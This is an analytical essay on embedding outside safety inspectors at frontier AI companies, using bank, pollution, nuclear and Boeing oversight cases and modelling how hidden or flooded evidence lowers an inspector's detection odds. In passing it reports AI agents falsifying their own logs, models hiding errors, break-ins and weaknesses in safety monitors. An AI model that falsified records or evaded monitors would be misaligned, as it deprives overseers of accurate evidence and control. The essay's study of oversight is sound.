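Economists have better evidence on what happens when supervisors leave. The clearest case is from 1983, when the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, moved to Dallas. The bank was one of twelve regional bodies that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. Its district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas.

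According to Bank Director, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department quit rather than move. Nine of the 11 who moved were clerical and administrative staff, which left two field agents to watch almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, treats the move as a natural experiment. Texas politicians had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s, and the official reason for moving was better transport, so the thrifts' condition had not caused the loss of supervisors. The study covers only federally chartered thrifts, which faced the same rules everywhere. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in risky property investments in the affected district with the change in other districts.

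Thrifts in the affected district increased the share of their assets in these investments by up to 5 percentage points more than other thrifts did. For a thrift with $100 million in assets, that is up to $5 million more in risky property. Thrifts had very little capital at the time, so even modest losses on the extra loans could bring many of them close to insolvency.

Texas had an oil bust in the 1980s, but Kandrac and Schlusche found no sign that oil prices accounted for the difference. The result also held when they compared the thrifts only with similar ones in a neighbouring district. Commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern. The extra risk-taking stopped about two years after the move, when examiners from other parts of the country came to help.

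This is strong evidence that supervision matters, but the supervisors who left Little Rock were not residents. They visited thrifts regularly, judged the quality of loans and managers, and could press a board to correct problems they found. Separate examiners mostly checked financial statements against the rules and had no authority to ask for corrections. The study therefore measures the effect on an industry of losing most of the supervisors who can use their judgement, not how much more those supervisors would have achieved if they had been stationed at each thrift.

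The effect of distance is easier to study when a regulator closes a local office. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) compares banks whose US regulator had closed the field office that supervised them with similar banks at the same time and place. The banks whose office had closed paid out more cash to their owners, borrowed more relative to their capital and lent more, all of which raised their risk of failure.

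*Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), by the same economists, found a stronger effect where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor. They think distance makes it harder to collect "soft information", the impressions and context that don't fit into a standard report. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The effects of regulatory office closures on bank behavior*, also found that banks lent more and took more risks after closures, followed by larger loan losses and more failures in 2008 and 2009. Nearby supervisors seem to have made banks set money aside for bad loans sooner and to have limited large payouts.

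In these studies, closing local supervisors' offices made banks less safe. If capture had made the supervisors mostly too friendly with their banks, the closures should have made the banks safer. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of local supervision outweigh the conflicts of interest. But that is an average over many banks, and it may not hold for frontier AI, which has only a few companies.

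The distance effect may also be smaller in AI, because a long drive matters less when the main evidence is a computer log. Closing an office can also disrupt relationships and staffing, so distance may not explain the whole effect. The value of informal conversation with staff probably does carry over.

### When extra inspections achieve little

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that more inspection doesn't automatically mean more safety. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants, a figure given in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. For a randomly chosen group of plants they doubled the rate of inspection and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. (This is a separate study from a better-known 2013 experiment in Gujarat on how to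 pay auditors.)

The plants that received the extra visits were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for violations, according to the working-paper version. But their compliance with the pollution rules improved only slightly, and the regulator was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, which emitted five times the legal limit.

The economists attribute this to poor targeting of the random visits, which mostly went to plants with less to find. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. According to the published abstract, an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one in the economists' model. That estimate comes from simulations based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding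 about compliance.

The Gujarat result is compatible with the bank studies. The thrifts lost nearly all of their supervisors, while the Gujarat plants got extra visits beyond those the regulator already thought most useful. Removing a good supervisor can therefore do a lot of harm even where extra, poorly targeted inspections help little.

Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a regulator would have more trouble deciding what to inspect inside each one than choosing which to visit. An inspector could spend a year attending meetings and reading harmless logs, so a large number of days on site doesn't show that an inspection was thorough. The Gujarat experiment supports letting inspectors follow their suspicions instead of a fixed list of checks.

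Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so their results don't support relying on suspicion alone. An inspector at an AI company would start with even less information, having no long record of which systems tend to fail. A few random checks would therefore be worth keeping, even if most find nothing, because the inspector may be suspicious of the wrong things.

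### Whether early sight leads to correction

The thrifts show why timing matters. Emergency examiners stopped the additional risk-taking, but they arrived after two years of bad lending. Kandrac and Schlusche found that more thrifts in the district failed and that each failure cost the government's insurance fund more. The published version of their study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), attributes the higher cost partly to delays in closing thrifts that were already insolvent.

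AI developers have their own reasons to want early warning. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack slowed its model development and caused great cost and delay in its research. A weakness in a monitor can be easy to fix if someone finds it before it leads to an incident, and OpenAI apparently patched the ones METR and Redwood reported without much difficulty.

A resident could then test whether the patches worked, which a visiting inspector can't do after leaving. But some problems have no easy patch. If a model has learned to hide its errors over months of training, the company may have to discard part of that training, and a company racing its competitors will be reluctant to do so. Finding the problem early reduces how much training is lost, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make the company discard it.

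### Would remote access do as well?

Critics of on-site work can point out that most of what an assessor needs is on a computer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe technical safeguards that would let outsiders examine a model's internals remotely without exposing the developer's secrets. Tlaie later co-wrote the Charnock paper, so the two positions are closer than they may seem.

Remote work also helps assessors protect their own secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators must keep some information, such as test questions, hidden from the developer. That is harder for an assessor who has to use the company's laptop. Remote assessors can also compare several companies at once, as METR did in its risk report.

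The best argument for working on site is security. Remote access to sensitive systems usually means sending login credentials over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy the model weights or remove safety controls. This worry is realistic, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a developer might well hesitate to send METR a key to an unreleased model.

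Charnock and colleagues also argue that someone on site gets quicker answers and more context. This is plausible and fits what Gopalan and colleagues found about driving distance. But Charnock and colleagues say the main benefit is deeper access to sensitive information, which a developer could in principle give to a remote assessor if it trusted the connection. Nobody has yet given two equally skilled teams the same access, one on site and one remote, to see which finds more.

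For now, whether an assessor needs to be on site probably depends on the task. An assessor can study a model's reasoning or finished logs remotely. Testing live monitors and permissions is better done on site, where mistakes are easier to contain and the people who built the system are nearby.

### Credibility that a company has not earned

An assessor's presence can make a company look safer than it is. People who hear that independent experts are working inside OpenAI may assume that those experts can look at everything and would speak up about anything serious. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they may talk to, and that the terms differ a lot from one assessor to the next. (Its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which OpenAI contests.)

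METR has been unusually frank about the pressures on it. In the risk report, it acknowledged that any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but attributed choices like these partly to its need for good relationships with the companies.

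METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though it receives access and computing credits from developers, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious motive for going easy on a company, but not the fear of losing access, which may matter more to an organisation whose work depends on it.

Supporters of embedding can reply that lending credibility is part of its purpose. A developer can't publish the details of its training to prove that it did nothing dangerous. Apollo Research argues that a third party could review the sensitive material and report only the conclusion, which would make the developer's claims more believable without revealing its secrets. This works if the assessor would have reported the opposite conclusion just as readily.

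The pilots give some reason to think so, because METR and Redwood publicly reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring soon after the company's most embarrassing incident. But readers got only a summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose. The objection is right about reports like that one, though it is much weaker against an assessor who can say publicly what they asked for and didn't get. Keeping assessors out would not make a company's own safety claims more trustworthy.

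### The cost in scarce experts

Few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues expect it to burden evaluators more than developers, and accept that evaluators may have to move staff from pre-release testing and research. Money seems to be less of a problem. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, but it can't quickly turn that money into experienced staff.

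The longer arrangements take much more staff time than the pilots did. If all six members of Apollo's team at OpenAI work full time for four months, they will spend 24 person-months on one company. The review of OpenAI's monitoring took two people three weeks, so 24 person-months would be enough for about 17 reviews of that size. Those could cover every frontier developer several times, though Apollo's work may go much deeper.

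Apollo argues that outside evaluators can save effort overall. Developers understand their own training runs better than a visitor will, but detecting a model that schemes against its developer takes different skills, which one evaluator could build up and use at several companies. Apollo adds that this only works if such reviews become normal rather than a one-off with a single cooperative company. Apollo's argument is stronger for specialists who move between developers than for residents who stay at one.

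The loss to the outside world also depends on what the experts would otherwise be doing. If models increasingly recognise tests, we will learn less from another month of conventional testing than we used to, and may learn more by spending that month on a developer's internal records. Tests of dangerous knowledge, for example in biology, still need specialists, but they can usually work outside the company. With so few qualified people, it makes sense to keep on-site teams small, have them work on monitoring and agent permissions, and bring in other specialists when the residents find something they can't judge.

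## What the company lets the inspector see

Even on site, an inspector depends on the company for most of the evidence. The company runs the databases, issues the passwords and knows which employee worked on what. Controlled visibility is the use of that position to keep unfavourable evidence from an inspector, or to make it harder to find. A company can do this in several ways:

- Withholding: it keeps a record back, or stops sending one that it used to send.
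- Selecting: it chooses which models, dates or files the inspector examines.
- Delaying: it hands over evidence too late for proper study.
- Flooding: it supplies so much material that the important part is hard to find.
- Steering staff: it decides which employees may talk to the inspector, or makes the others afraid to.

A company may have a good security reason to refuse an inspector's request, and no inspector can look at everything. A limit on access is controlled visibility only if the company would have chosen differently had the evidence been flattering. Outsiders can rarely tell, because they don't know what the missing evidence contains.

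Companies also fail to show inspectors things because they don't know those things exist or matter. OpenAI's first data on the Hugging Face attack had gaps, for instance, but nobody has shown that the company meant to hide anything. Anthropic couldn't have told an inspector about its models' break-ins before it noticed them.

It is especially hard to tell whether a company is delaying access in order to conceal something. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outside testers had with models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, and SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Such short windows could result from a tight launch schedule rather than a wish to conceal, but testers lose the same amount of time in both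 cases.

Whether a company is hiding information or doesn't know which information is important matters mainly because the remedies differ. A company that doesn't know needs better records and an inspector who explores. If the company is hiding something, the inspector needs a way to check its answers against a source the company doesn't control, and someone must be able to punish the company for false answers.

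### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers get into financial trouble. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades. One of the office's traders in London had built positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners based at JPMorgan Chase, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had a team there too. The main account of what they saw is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The bank's credit derivatives portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, measured by the net amount of debt the contracts covered, then tripled to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The bank did not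 alert the OCC to either increase, and it left the portfolio's results out of its routine reports.

Early in 2012, as losses mounted, the OCC stopped receiving some of the office's monthly reports. The bank had also told the OCC that it planned to shrink the office's trading book. When examiners eventually asked about the trades, the bank gave them general assurances and figures for the whole office, which hid the losses in one part of it. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had also temporarily stopped the daily profit and loss reports on the investment bank, a separate division, because he thought the OCC was getting too much information.

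The examiners still had enough information to start asking questions. The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and reports that reached the OCC showed breaches. The office also adopted a new model that halved its value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose on a bad day, overnight. The OCC didn't investigate the breaches, question the new model, or notice that the monthly reports had stopped.

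An earlier confrontation may help explain this. In 2010 the OCC criticised the office for not documenting its investment decisions properly. Its head, Ina Drew, objected strongly and told an examiner there was little need for more limits or reports. The OCC did not check afterwards that the office had fixed the problem.

In 2014 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed the New York Fed's role. A Federal Reserve team had recommended a full examination of the Chief Investment Office for 2009, and another team planned a narrower one in 2010. The New York Fed carried out neither, partly because of competing priorities, staff turnover and a reorganisation, and it didn't discuss the risks with the OCC. The inspector general could not say whether either examination would have uncovered the problems that led to the losses.

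JPMorgan withheld information, but its examiners also failed to use the evidence they had and their legal power to demand more. Another 65 people might not have helped. Someone with a list of the reports due each month would have noticed that some were missing. An inspector at an AI company could keep a similar list for monitoring logs and test results with almost no effort.

### Tokyo Electric and the engineer who wrote to the regulator

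Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plants, falsified records of its own inspections for years. Kei Sugaoka, a General Electric engineer, inspected a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1989 and found cracks in its steam dryer, a large component above the core. He later said Tokyo Electric had his team edit the cracks out of the inspection video.

In 2000 he wrote to Japan's nuclear regulator. According to *Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant* (Norimitsu Onishi and Ken Belson, *New York Times*, 2011), the regulator disclosed his identity to Tokyo Electric, despite a new law protecting whistleblowers. The disclosure effectively ended his chances of working in the industry. The regulator also told the company to inspect its own reactors instead of sending investigators, and let the reactors keep running for two more years.

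In August 2002 the regulator finally announced 29 suspected cases of falsification, involving 13 reactors at three plants. Some concerned cracks in the shroud, the steel cylinder around a reactor's core. Tokyo Electric's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks. It also emerged that during government tests in 1991 and 1992, staff had pumped air into the containment of the same Fukushima reactor to make it appear to leak less than it did. Having an official watch would therefore not have been enough to prevent the deception.

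The cracks did not cause the 2011 meltdown, but the case is a warning about how inspectors handle contact with staff. Sugaoka told the regulator about something its own inspections had missed for more than ten years, and the regulator gave his name to the company he had accused. After that, other engineers who knew about falsified records had good reason to keep quiet. An inspector who is careless with a source's name can thus deter staff from talking, even if the company does nothing to stop them.

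### OpenAI's terms for its assessors

OpenAI has put in writing several limits on what inspectors can see. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had named four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before findings are published. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the assessment agreements, with protocols for scoping, on-site security, disputes and employee discussions.

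Apollo Research is checking whether OpenAI's models subvert the controls on them, and has publicly explained the terms of its access. It can study relevant code and training data, see the reasoning and rewards from training runs, and send questions to intermediate versions of a model. UA.News reports that this access covers only the claims, models and periods that the two sides agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would put security or its intellectual property at risk, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

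Contact with staff is more restricted. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports that follow-up questions about confidential information go through the company. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale says none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

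Apollo also can't publish an employee's claim without either a formal attestation from OpenAI, meaning a statement the company stands behind, or independent evidence that establishes the claim. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

Critics object most to the rules on staff. Von Arx argues that employees tell assessors what they have missed, and she mocks the idea of an "employee" who may discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Mother Jones adds that Transluce, too, has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a complaint from Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one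 model's training". The same report says Transluce did not consider its access employee-like either.

OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Apollo knew the terms when it signed and called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

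Some of these limits are reasonable. One employee's recollection may be wrong, and a company can fairly want to correct it before it appears in a public report. An approved list also gives the people on it clear permission to talk. The right to publish a refusal is valuable because readers who know that OpenAI would not confirm a statement can draw their own conclusions. METR and Redwood had no comparable right over the redactions in their summary of OpenAI's monitoring.

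Asking for attestation also requires the assessor to tell the company what it has heard, which may matter more than the delay. If only three approved employees knew the fact, OpenAI could probably guess who mentioned it. An employee who foresees this will be careful about saying anything awkward, and an employee who isn't on the approved list can't have a serious conversation with Apollo without the company knowing. Japan's regulator exposed an informant by passing on their name, and these terms could expose one even if no name is given.

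### The dismissals of October 2026

About six weeks before it announced these agreements, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and both link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three employees wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

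Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that it gave him no details and nothing in writing. He suspected another motive because he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post).

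Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied that safety concerns or speaking out had anything to do with the dismissals. It said an investigation had found that all three employees broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It described a "significant breach of trust" but gave no details, saying it normally keeps employment matters private. An internal memo said the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in the three employees' letter, which included continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

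Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have found real breaches that it can't describe without exposing more private information. It may also have applied its rules more strictly to people it found inconvenient. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR in November, but on narrower terms than METR wanted.

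Either way, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to talk. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, 2026). He is an interested party, and there is no survey of OpenAI's staff to confirm his account. But a cautious employee could conclude that dealing with evaluators is risky without knowing why OpenAI fired Korbak. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing exactly what staff may tell an assessor, and it could do so without discussing anyone's case.

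### How much hidden evidence costs an inspector

An invented example shows how these controls affect what an inspector finds. Suppose that an AI developer's agents produce 1,000 unusual events in a month, 10 of them serious, and that the inspector has time to review 50. If he or she reviews *n* events out of *N*, of which *K* are serious, the chance of catching at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

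C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no serious event. The formula assumes that the inspector draws at random and recognises a serious event when reading one.

| Situation | Serious events available | Chance of finding at least one in 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector samples the full list | 10 in 1,000 | 40% |
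| The company first removes 8 of the 10 | 2 in 992 | 10% |
| The company instead adds 9,000 harmless events | 10 in 10,000 | 5% |
| A staff tip narrows the search to 100 events that contain 5 of the 10 | 5 in 100 | 97% |

Removing eight of the ten events cuts the chance from 40% to 10%. To get back to 40%, the inspector would have to review about 225 events instead of 50. If the company had removed all ten, reviewing more events would not help. Flooding does even more damage here, and it doesn't require the company to lie or delete anything. A developer could do it by accident, by running more agents.

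The tip helps most because it raises the share of serious events in what the inspector reads from 1% to 5% and lets the inspector read half of the smaller pile. It would still help if the company had already removed eight of the ten serious events. If the smaller pile of a hundred events then contained just one of the remaining two, the inspector would have a 50% chance of finding it. An employee might also mention that some records had disappeared, which no sample of the remaining records could reveal.

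A tip can be wrong. If the hundred events it points to include nothing serious, an inspector who uses all 50 reviews on them will find nothing. The inspector can guard against this by using 40 reviews on those events and 10 on a random sample of everything else. This lowers the chance of finding something serious only from 97% to 93% when the tip is good, and raises it from zero to about 11% when the tip is useless.

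### Which remedies would help most

Access parity leaves the company much less able to choose what the inspector sees, because the inspector can open files without asking for approval. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) shows that this is practical. It records that Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Charnock and colleagues' standard also requires the company to explain any refusal, so the inspector can challenge the stated reason.

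However, JPMorgan's examiners had wider legal rights than most of the bank's employees and still didn't ask. Parity also leaves out whatever the comparable employee can't see, such as executives' discussions about whether to delay a launch. An inspector who suspects a problem there needs the power to request more.

Internal messages would show an inspector what staff worry about before anyone writes a formal report. But if inspectors read every channel every day, employees will probably move their frank conversations elsewhere, as bank staff have done. In 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million after it failed to record employees' business discussions on WhatsApp and other private channels. A sensible compromise would give inspectors access to the technical and incident channels by default, and let them search the rest when they are following up a particular concern.

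Letting the inspector choose which samples to review takes little effort and should be part of every agreement. It stops a company from offering only its best weeks, but it works only if the list of events is complete, so the inspector needs an independent count of those events. At an AI developer, the inspector could compare the number of recorded agent runs with the computing time the agents used. Much more computing time than the recorded runs explain would suggest that records are missing, as they were from OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

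Direct read access to the logs goes further and makes both withholding and delay harder, because the inspector sees the original system instead of a copy the company has prepared. The company can also give the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed the log. Neither measure helps with events that the system never recorded or recorded falsely. Agents can falsify their own records, as OpenAI's did, so an inspector would need to read logs that the agents can't write to, such as network and server logs.

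Unannounced requests matter less at an AI developer than at a factory, where an inspector who arrives unannounced can find a valve open. A resident inspector is already in the building, so only the request itself can be a surprise. If the company then needs three days to extract the data, it can use that time to decide what to include. Unannounced requests are therefore much more useful when the inspector can run the search personally.

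A duty to volunteer information helps when an inspector has access but doesn't know there is anything to look for. Section 50.9 of the US nuclear regulations gives plant owners two working days to report information they recognise as significant for public safety. British financial firms must tell their regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined JPMorgan £137.6 million over the London Whale trades in 2013, partly because the bank had not been open with it.

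That fine came after the loss, which the duty had not prevented. But because of the duty, the bank could not defend itself by saying that nobody had asked. An embedded assessor could write a similar duty into a contract, but its strongest penalty would probably be to leave. And a company can volunteer only what it knows and recognises as important, so the duty does little about problems the company honestly misses.

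Protected contact with staff helps the inspector most in the invented example, and probably in practice. American nuclear rules forbid plant owners from punishing employees who take safety concerns to the NRC, and from signing agreements with employees that discourage them from doing so. California's SB 53 gives similar protection to AI company employees who work on the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. This part of the law doesn't cover reports to outside assessors, so it wouldn't protect an OpenAI engineer who took the same concern to Apollo.

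The simplest improvement would be to add licensed assessors to the list. The contract should also let any employee approach the assessor without the company knowing, and forbid the assessor from revealing who spoke. Confidentiality needs to be in place before an investigation starts. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, a 2024 investigation that followed the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew.

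Companies will worry that an unrestricted channel would also carry trade secrets, grudges and mistakes. The assessor would address most of these concerns by treating what employees say as leads, looking for records that confirm them, and publishing only what the records support. OpenAI's terms already allow Apollo to do this when it can establish a fact independently. The terms would work much better if Apollo could hear from anyone and then look beyond the agreed models and periods.

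Blocking the channel may not keep concerns inside the company either. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that in November Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for a story about unreleased models at the two companies that were hard to control. A journalist can publish such a warning but usually can't check it against the logs.

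If a developer would accept only two of these remedies, the best two would be protected staff contact and direct read access to logs. Employees can tell the inspector where to look, and the inspector can check what they said against the logs. Neither remedy needs a new law, although a contract protects employees less reliably than a statute does.

### How likely this is to recur

Selecting and steering have already happened in AI, openly and by contract, and will almost certainly continue wherever the company writes the terms. Flooding is also very likely, because AI developers produce far more records than anyone can read, and the volume grows each month. Most flooding will be unintentional, but it will be just as hard to deal with.

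Deliberate withholding is less certain, because no public evidence shows that an AI developer has secretly kept an important finding from an assessor it had admitted. But companies do have a motive. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry to role focused on AI reasoning* quotes a 2024 letter in which current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Companies also have the opportunity, since they usually know about a problem before the inspector does.

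JPMorgan, Tokyo Electric and Boeing employees working on the 737 MAX all kept important facts from regulators that had far more power than METR or Apollo has. If several frontier developers host inspectors for a decade, at least one serious case of deliberate withholding is more likely than not. This forecast is based on analogy with other industries and on the incentive to withhold, since launches worth billions of dollars may depend on what an inspector reports. Legal penalties should make such cases rarer, although JPMorgan withheld information despite facing them.

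## Whether the inspector can recognise a danger

Access is of little use to an inspector who can't tell a dangerous finding from a harmless one. Regulators often fail to hire enough people who understand the newest part of a firm's work, so they commonly delegate the checking to the firm's own specialists, who know the product best and cost the public nothing.

Engineers need practice to keep their judgement. A regulator that passes the difficult work to the firm will, after some years, employ fewer people who have done that work. Its staff will then be less able to tell when the firm's specialists are wrong, which gives the regulator another reason to delegate.

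### How the FAA delegated the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented example. Two crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The fullest account of the approval process is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it and its language is harsh, but an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reached many of the same conclusions about delegation.

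The FAA has let manufacturers' employees act on its behalf for more than 50 years. Under the older arrangement, it appointed engineers individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which let companies like Boeing choose and manage their own units of such employees. Boeing paid and supervised the roughly 1,500 "authorized representatives" in its unit, who judged for the FAA whether designs met its rules. Boeing managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA's engineers, partly so that the FAA's engineers would have fewer questions to answer.

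This system had reasonable arguments behind it. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate too, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk designs and keep anything novel or safety-critical for itself.

The FAA did not keep to that on the MAX. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft's approval, Boeing had 79 of 91. According to the international panel, the FAA at first kept system safety documents for MCAS but later delegated them to Boeing.

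The panel counted 45 FAA employees in the office that oversaw Boeing. Of these, 24 were engineers, about one for every 62 representatives, and only six of the engineers were senior. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff, some of them new engineers with little experience of airworthiness. The panel thought the engineers reviewing the MAX may have lacked the insight to assess it because they had been so little involved in it. The FAA had delegated work because it had too few engineers, and this left the remaining engineers less able to check that work.

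An inspector who can't judge the engineering can still check whether a form is complete. A 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the problems the FAA identified in delegated work were often minor, such as paperwork errors.

### What Boeing's representatives knew

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines affected the plane's stability in some flight conditions. At a meeting in June 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that this person told the FAA.

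The year before, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them passed the result on.

In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about how pilots would cope if MCAS kept activating, as happened in both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

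In March 2016 Boeing's programme managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

Some of this silence was allowed. Boeing had no duty to disclose the simulator result, for example. Pressure from the company may also have discouraged its representatives from speaking openly. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

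Concealment explains much of the failure, but not all. According to CBS News, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said Boeing gave the FAA "a massive amount of data" without ever highlighting MCAS as new. The committee also faulted the agency for asking too few questions. It believes that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower other flight controls. This is easier to see in hindsight, but Boeing's own representatives had come close to saying it before the two crashes.

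### Reform, and the return of delegation

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot. The FAA must approve individual representatives, and must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates work on a critical system. The Act also penalises managers who interfere with representatives.

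These rules closely match the problems behind the MCAS failure, but they do less to build skill. The FAA still needs engineers who can tell whether an assumption is sound.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 because four bolts that should have held it in place were missing. The fault was in production rather than design. Since 2019 the FAA had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, rather than delegating the final check, but its check of this aircraft did not find the fault. By then a cabin wall would have covered the place where the bolts belonged.

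Michael Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA sent more inspectors into the factories of Boeing and its main fuselage supplier to watch the work and talk to mechanics. It also capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, as Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026) recounts. The FAA let Boeing raise production in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that FAA inspectors stayed in the plants through that month's government shutdown.

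Boeing has also regained authority that it lost after the crashes. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely. The FAA (2026) reported that eight months of data showed comparable quality findings in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates from July 20, 2026.

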